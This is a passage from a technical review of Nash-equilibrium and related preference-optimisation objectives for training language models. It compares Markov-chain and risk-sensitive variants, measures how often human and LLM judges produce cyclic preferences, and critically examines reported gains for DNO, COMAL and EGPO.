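Each step applies the best penalised revision from SRPO, using only the previous response, so the sequence of responses is a Markov chain. The target policy is the chain's long-run frequencies. The argument for this approach is that a Nash policy is designed for a worst-case opponent, while people who improve a text usually revise the version in front of them. The developer also has to build only one sampler, which can be reused at every step.

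The chain always converges to its long-run frequencies. Let s be the largest error when P(y' beats y) / tau is approximated as closely as possible by a term for y plus a term for y'. Each step multiplies the distance to the long-run frequencies by at most 1 − exp(−2s). If s is zero, the next response doesn't depend on the current one, and a single step gives the reward-based policy. In example A with tau = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, s is 5/3 and this bound is 0.96, although the distance actually shrinks by about a third per step.

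When s is small, the chain and the regularised equilibrium are nearly the same. Both equal the reward-based policy plus the same correction for cyclic preferences, up to an error that vanishes faster than s. Two steps of either procedure are enough to capture this correction. In example A with tau = 1, both policies are about (0.35, 0.31, 0.34). With tau = 0.1, the chain gives (0.38, 0.26, 0.36) and the equilibrium gives (0.39, 0.17, 0.44). As tau shrinks, the chain moves around the cycle from 1 to 3 to 2, so each response appears a third of the time, regardless of how large the majorities are.

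The chain can also abandon a Condorcet winner. Suppose response 1 beats each of three others in 51 per cent of comparisons, and the others form a cycle in which each beats the next 90 per cent of the time. The best reply to any of those three is another of the three, so the chain rarely returns to response 1 once it has left. With tau = 0.05 and a uniform reference policy, the chain gives response 1 less than once in a thousand steps, while the regularised equilibrium gives it 29 per cent of the time. As tau shrinks, the chain gives response 1 even less often, while the equilibrium moves towards always giving it. A Stackelberg leader would also choose response 1, because no follower can beat it. The chain fails because it follows each revision without taking into account the revisions that come after.

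The work is theoretical. It includes a simulation with 20 responses, in which the chain and the equilibrium almost coincide, but no language model.

### Risk-sensitive players

In all these games a player cares about the average result. A response that wins half its comparisons against every rival has the same average as one that wins 90 per cent against half its rivals and 10 per cent against the rest. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, published in May 2026, want training to tell these apart, because good average performance can hide serious failures. They replace the win rate w(y) with a risk-adjusted value R(y, pi), which gives more weight to the rivals in pi that y does badly against. The equilibrium then satisfies

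pi(y) proportional to reference(y) × exp( R(y, pi) / tau ).

R can be the average over the worst quarter of rivals, which would give the two responses above values of 0.5 and 0.1. It can also be entropic risk, which weights bad results exponentially. If R is the plain average, the formula gives the ordinary regularised equilibrium.

The two players' risk-adjusted payoffs need not sum to 1, because both can be pessimistic about the same contest. But the players face identical problems, so one model can play both sides. Horwitz and colleagues prove that a look-ahead method like EGPO converges at a linear rate if tau is at least twice a number that measures how strongly the risk adjustment distorts the game.

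That condition can be hard to meet. In example A with the worst-quarter measure, it requires tau to be at least 1.2, far above the values developers use. Without a penalty, the same game has a range of equilibria, including (1/12, 1/4, 2/3) and (1/12, 1/2, 5/12). An opponent who always gives response 1 beats the second of these 61 per cent of the time.

Horwitz and colleagues tested the idea on safety prompts, counting a win only if a response was both preferred and less harmful, and then looked at the worst eighth of the prompts. In that eighth, on randomly chosen prompts, a model trained with entropic risk won 37 per cent of comparisons and an otherwise similar risk-neutral model won 27 per cent. On the prompts with the most severe safety violations, they won 61 and 57 per cent respectively. The reported uncertainty on random prompts is about 10 percentage points for each model, and the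 worst eighth of 100 samples is only about a dozen. Other risk settings did less well, and both worst-case-average versions scored slightly below the risk-neutral model on the most severe prompts.

The paper is motivated by harm to particular users and failures on particular prompts, but the version it analyses is averse to variation in the opponent's responses. P is already averaged over judges, so a response that a tenth of people find harmful looks the same as one that everybody finds slightly worse. The general framework can also apply risk aversion to groups of judges or prompts. In the paper's tests, a version that gave more weight to the worst-performing severity groups did slightly worse than the version based on the opponent's responses.

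### The objectives side by side

The table applies the objectives to example A with a uniform reference policy. The fixed opponent picks uniformly at random, and the risk-sensitive players use the worst quarter. When many players share one judge and each receives the average of its pairwise payoffs, the target is the same as in the two-player equilibrium.

| Objective | Policy for tau = 0.1 | Best opponent's win rate against it | Policy as the penalty vanishes | What must be known |
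|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against a fixed opponent | (0.56, 0.15, 0.29) | 54.1% | (1, 0, 0) | Each response's win rate against that opponent |
| Equilibrium | (0.39, 0.17, 0.44) | 52.1% | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | Every pair, or new comparisons as the policy changes |
| Stackelberg leader | (0.48, 0.08, 0.44) | 53.9% | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | How each response does against its strongest rivals |
| Markov chain | (0.38, 0.26, 0.36) | 54.1% | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | Which revisions beat each response |
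| Risk-sensitive equilibrium | (0.29, 0.04, 0.67) | 52.5% | Not unique without a penalty | How each response's results vary across the current policy's responses |

With tau = 0.1, no opponent wins more than about 54 per cent of comparisons against any of these policies. As the penalty shrinks, the differences grow, and the best opponent's win rate approaches 60 per cent against the fixed-opponent policy, 57 per cent against the Markov chain's policy and 55 per cent against the leader.

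The fixed-opponent policy needs the least information, only three win rates, which can be estimated from stored comparisons. The leader and the chain need a model that takes a response as input. This model can also be trained on stored comparisons if they cover the relevant pairs. The risk-sensitive equilibrium needs the most information, because the developer has to distinguish a rival that usually wins from one that happened to win once. One judgement per rival is enough to estimate an average but not to make this distinction, so the developer needs a preference model or repeated judgements of the same pair.

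## What preference data and trained models show

The objectives differ most on preferences like those in example A, where no response beats all the others. If real judges rarely produce such cycles, the equilibrium and a well-fitted reward will often favour the same response, and a developer has less reason to collect the extra data. It is therefore worth measuring how often cycles occur and whether models trained towards the equilibrium are better than models trained with DPO.

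### A theorem that makes cycles look inevitable

Liu, Long and colleagues prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. They assume the random-ranking model described earlier, in which each response has a fixed weight, with n responses and three or more judges. The chance that the majority preferences contain at least one cycle is then at least

1 − c1 × exp(−c2 × n),

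where c1 and c2 are positive constants that don't depend on n.

A simple case shows where the exponential comes from. Three judges can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these give a cycle, so with equal weights any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. If the n responses are split into n/3 separate groups of three, the rankings within different groups are independent, so the chance that no group forms a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3), or about 0.3 per cent for 300 responses.

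The theorem is weaker evidence about human preferences than it seems. In this model, a randomly drawn judge ranks response i above response j with probability weight(i) / (weight(i) + weight(j)). This is the Bradley–Terry model with the logarithms of the weights as scores, so the full population of judges has no cycles. Cycles appear because the panel samples only a few judges. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three produces a cycle about 2.5 per cent of the time, and a large enough panel would almost never do so. Adding responses creates more near-ties that a small panel can rank in the wrong order. The cycles are sampling noise unless the panel's members are the only people whose preferences matter.

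The equilibrium policy can always give the same response even when preferences contain a cycle. In an example from Liu, Long and colleagues, responses 1, 2 and 3 form a cycle, with P(1 beats 2) = 0.51, P(2 beats 3) = 0.51 and P(3 beats 1) = 0.54, while response 4 beats them in 53, 52 and 51 per cent of comparisons respectively. Response 4 is a Condorcet winner, so the equilibrium policy always gives it. With uniform mu, DPO and IPO also rank it first, because it has the highest average win rate. If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle, so the share of prompts with a cycle is an upper limit on how often the equilibrium policy has to mix.

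### Cycles among human judges

The most careful of these measurements comes from *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), in which ten professional designers, in two groups of five, compared images from four text-to-image models. For each of nine criteria, such as typography or overall preference, one group compared all six pairs of images on each of 80 prompts. In the released data, no individual designer's judgements contain a cycle, but the majority preferences form a cycle on 6 to 15 per cent of prompts, depending on the criterion. For overall preference, the figure is 15 per cent in both groups.

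Zhu and colleagues calculated that five people ranking at random would produce a cycle on 21 per cent of prompts, a baseline for separating noise from shared taste. All nine observed rates were lower, four of them significantly. Samples from older datasets in the same format, with five people and four items each, had cycles in 11 per cent of cases for sushi, 15 per cent for films and 6 per cent for photo-style images.

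Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common order, with individual noise added. If so, many of the cycles may be due to chance, because the panel had only five people. Nearly half of all pairs split three to two, and one changed vote would reverse the majority on any of them. Finding out which cycles would remain requires a much larger panel to judge the same images.

They also argue that the low rates rule out factions with different tastes, but that doesn't follow. If three designers hold one ranking and two hold the opposite one, the majority always follows the three, so there is no cycle however deeply the two groups disagree.

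People's votes on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard contain at least one cycle, which *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) identifies among three small, early models: RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-Snoozy. One model on the leaderboard still beats all the others. These preferences between models are averaged over all the prompts users happened to submit, so the cycle needn't exist for any single prompt.

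Researchers built the cycles in some datasets of "cyclic preferences". *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) takes responses that GPT-4 had rated on several qualities and changes which quality decides each comparison. Response A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The resulting sets of 216 to 363 cases can be used to test whether a preference model can learn a cycle. Neither these sets nor the HelpSteer matrices that Chen and colleagues used to simulate repeated IPO are evidence of how often judges produce cycles.

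### Cycles among language-model judges

Most experiments with equilibrium methods use a language model as the judge, so cycles in its preferences matter as much as cycles in people's. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured these cycles on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo each compared every pair of answers from three models. Because such judges often favour an answer for being first or for being second, they compared each pair twice in each order.

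| Models compared | Cycles with GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Cycles with GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One clearly best, the other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two close, the third clearly worse | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25 per cent of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo was close to guessing. On more than 96 per cent of instructions, at least one of its three verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. GPT-4 Turbo did much better. Some of its cycles remained even on instructions where all three verdicts were the same in both orders, so the order of the answers explains only some of the cycles.

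These cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions. Among 20 models, no three had win rates that formed a cycle. But the win rates still didn't fit a single set of scores exactly. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time, but it won 72 per cent.

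Cycle rates for other judges vary widely. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7 per cent of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama 4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports only 2 per cent for GPT-4o on another dataset, Nectar, using a method that averages over the grades the judge might give. None of these rates is directly comparable with those for the designers, because the rates expected by chance differ. A majority vote among five people with random but consistent rankings produces a cycle over a given three items only about 7 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a single judge who tosses a coin for each pair.

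Researchers disagree about what a judge's cycles mean. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes a tradition, going back to the statisticians Kendall and Smith, of counting cycles to test whether a judge is reliable, and cites evidence that cycles are more common when the items are close in quality. On this view, a cycle is a mistake, and a policy that mixes in response to it is fitting the judge's errors. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation, that a model's choices may reflect several competing orderings, each of them consistent, and that combining many of its answers can produce cycles. Such a judge resembles a population with different tastes, which is the case the game was designed for.

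The effect of having a judge reason before its verdict doesn't fully support either view. Xu and colleagues found that reasoning made the judge less sensitive to the order of the responses but increased cycles in its preferences. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, reasoning increased both accuracy and cycles.

Cycles may be a smaller problem than automatic judges' disagreement with people. Zhu and colleagues compared nine automatic image judges with the majority choice of the designers. Each judge agreed with the majority on 50 to 54 per cent of pairs, and random guessing would agree on 50 per cent.

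### First results from trained models

The earliest tests showed that equilibrium methods could train language models. In 2023 Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text, and the best version of Nash-MD won most of its comparisons with a baseline trained with a reward model. In 2024 Wu, Sun and colleagues used SPPO to raise a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 from 17 to 29 per cent. They used a small, separate preference model to compare responses during training.

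Rosset and colleagues reported the largest early gain, also in 2024. Six rounds of DNO raised another 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on the same test from 7 to 33 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the example answers and the ratings during training, and was also the opponent in the test. Training also at least doubled the length of the model's answers.

Language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the AlpacaEval win rates above are length-controlled. They are regression estimates of how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's.

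### What accounts for the gains of Direct Nash Optimization

In 2026, Tsai and colleagues published a detailed study of DNO's design choices, based on experiments they ran in 2024 on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1. They split UltraFeedback's 63,967 prompts into three parts, one per round. For each prompt, the model wrote five answers and GPT-4o wrote a sixth. GPT-4o also supplied the ratings and judged the final test, which compared the trained models with GPT-4o and an older GPT-4.

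| | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| Llama, DPO on stored data | 37.0% | 37.6% | 2,173 |
| Llama, DNO after one round | 39.0% | 43.0% | 3,281 |
| Llama, DNO after three rounds | 45.3% | 48.3% | 3,786 |
| Mistral before training | 6.8% | 5.5% | 1,375 |
| Mistral, DPO on stored data | 7.1% | 5.9% | 1,465 |
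| Mistral, DNO after three rounds | 18.4% | 18.5% | 7,506 |

The gains over DPO are large, but the two methods used different training data. DPO's pairs used stored UltraFeedback answers, which older and often weaker models had written. DNO's pairs included newly generated answers, some of them from GPT-4o. Against the older GPT-4, DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 66.4 per cent, compared with 64.9 per cent for DNO after two rounds and 70.2 per cent after three.

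Tsai and colleagues also ran online DPO, which would have been the fairer comparison, but it finished below the untrained model at 29.9 per cent. They tried only two learning rates for it and draw no conclusion from the result.

To find out which parts of DNO matter, they removed or changed one at a time, using Llama and a slightly different setup.

| Variant | Length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
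|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| Without GPT-4o's answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| GPT-4o's answer always counts as the winner | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that GPT-4o's answer wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| Without pairs from earlier rounds | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

The last variant started from a different checkpoint. A matching run that kept the earlier pairs reached 44.9 per cent.

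Every part of the procedure seems to matter on the length-controlled measure, but three of the four variants are within a point of the full procedure on raw win rate. The adjustment for length therefore produces most of the differences. It raises the score of the run with the longest answers and lowers all the others, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a correction for judges who like long answers. Tsai and colleagues say they have not checked the adjustment for answers this long.

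Two other choices, the number of samples per prompt and the minimum gap in rating, made little difference. With one, three, five or seven samples per prompt, the length-controlled win rate stayed between 43.9 and 46.0 per cent, although the number of training pairs rose from about 6,700 to 68,800. Raising the minimum gap from one point to five cut the number of pairs from about 149,000 to 1,800, and the win rate stayed between 36.6 and 39.0 per cent. In the theory, only a large gap justifies using DPO's loss in place of the exact one, so the approximation gets little support from a win rate that changed so little with the gap.

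The runs with different gaps also show how uncertain the other results are. One run used the same two-point gap as the full procedure but scored 37.7 per cent instead of 43.9. It used different training scripts with a limit of 2,000 steps per round. The difference in scores is about as large as the effect of removing GPT-4o's answers, and Tsai and colleagues trained each version only once.

A further problem is that GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and the opponent. Tsai and colleagues cite an estimate by Li and colleagues that a judge's bias towards models trained on its own data averages about 24 per cent on their measure, compared with 3 to 9 per cent when the judge and the source of the data are only related. As a partial check, Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the rater with Llama 3.1 70B for the Llama model and Mistral Large for the Mistral model. The Llama model kept 62 per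 cent of its gains and the Mistral model kept 82 per cent. GPT-4o was still the final judge, so how much of the remaining gains reflects its preferences can't be determined from this check.

None of these results isolates the effect of the game formulation, because the ratings used in practical DNO can't represent cyclic preferences. Without GPT-4o's answers, the procedure is close to ordinary repeated DPO, and it scored the same 37.0 per cent as DPO trained on stored data, though with a different training budget. Tsai and colleagues also note that SimPO, a DPO variant that involves no game, raised an earlier 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 44.7 per cent on the public leaderboard, above the 70-billion-parameter version's 34.4 per cent.

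### Tests in which one judge trains and evaluates

The language-model experiments with COMAL compare more methods on equal terms. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback prompts. They averaged the preferences of two reward models to imitate a population with mixed tastes, and used the result as the judge in both training and the main evaluation.

That judge's preferences can't form a cycle. Suppose the two reward models give response y leads of a and b over y'. The average of the two logistic probabilities is above one half exactly when a + b is positive, so the majority always prefers the response with the higher total reward. Without a penalty, the equilibrium policy gives the response with the highest total, which a single reward could also identify. The experiment can therefore show whether an algorithm trains well, but not whether the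 game handles preferences that a reward can't express.

The table shows each method's win rate against DPO according to the training judge, and its scores on two public tests judged by GPT-4. Iterated IPO here means IPO trained on fresh answers, with the reference policy reset each round.

| | Against DPO, training judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
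| Llama, DPO | 50.0% | 48.6 | 33.0 |
| Llama, iterated IPO | 78.6% | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| Llama, INPO | 73.5% | 51.6 | 41.0 |
| Llama, COMAL | 78.6% | 53.5 | 41.3 |
| Qwen, DPO | 50.0% | 34.8 | 54.3 |
| Qwen, iterated IPO | 76.7% | 42.9 | 64.5 |
| Qwen, INPO | 76.4% | 39.8 | 62.2 |
| Qwen, COMAL | 79.5% | 42.2 | 63.0 |

All three methods that collect fresh answers beat DPO by similar margins. DPO had only one round, with answers from the starting model. The table has no DPO run repeated on fresh answers, and iterated IPO can't substitute for one because in theory it is plain self-play. So the results can't separate the benefit of fresh data from the benefit of the game. Other research suggests that fresh data alone helps a lot. Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), cited by Tsai and colleagues, found that training on answers refreshed every few updates did about as well as fully online training and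 far better than training on stored data.

COMAL's advantage over iterated IPO is clearer in direct comparisons by the training judge, where it won 60 per cent of the time with Llama and 57 per cent with Qwen. The Llama figure compares COMAL after 18 rounds with iterated IPO's best version, after about six. COMAL also switched to much smaller steps after its sixth round, while the main iterated IPO run did not. The Qwen comparison is cleaner because every method used the same setting throughout. With GPT-4 as the judge, COMAL was ahead of iterated IPO in only one of the four comparisons. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues note that Arena-Hard uses a single fixed opponent, which COMAL isn't optimised for, but AlpacaEval does too.

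Zhou and colleagues tested EGPO on Gemma 2 2B with prompts about safety. They trained a preference model on public data and treated its outputs as the true preferences. They used this same model to train the policies, to choose the two best checkpoints of each method and to make the final comparisons. EGPO's checkpoints beat the starting model 77 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the best checkpoints of Nash-MD and of a form of online IPO. In direct comparisons, EGPO won 53 to 56 per cent of the time against Nash-MD and 51 to 53 per cent against Magnetic Preference Optimization. All methods trained for ten passes over the data, but EGPO takes two gradient steps per update. The study did not include a DPO baseline.

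Zhou and colleagues interpret their results as showing non-transitive preferences, because Magnetic Preference Optimization did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the starting model but beat Nash-MD head to head. However, both methods beat the starting model and one beats the other, so the three have a consistent order, not a cycle. The differences that suggest non-transitivity are only a few percentage points.

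### What win rates reveal about the duality gap

The duality gap would be the natural measure of success, but Zhou et al. and Liu, Oikonomou et al. calculated it only in small simulated games. For the language models, they report win rates, which give a lower bound on the gap. If a rival beats a policy with probability p, the gap is at least 2p − 1.

In the COMAL experiment with Llama, this puts DPO's gap at 0.57 or more, INPO's at 0.28 or more and iterated IPO's at 0.20 or more. No model in the comparison beat COMAL, and none beat EGPO in the other experiment, so the lower bound on their gaps is zero. Any model has that bound until it is compared with a stronger one. The other models were trained to do well in general, and a model trained specifically to beat COMAL might succeed.

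Researchers could test this by freezing the trained model and training a challenger against it with the same judge. The challenger's win rate would be only a lower bound on the highest win rate any challenger could reach, but it would be much more informative than a table of models that never trained against each other. If the target is a regularised equilibrium, as it is for EGPO, the challenger would also have to stay about as close to the reference policy as the frozen model does, because that equilibrium can lose to policies further from the reference.
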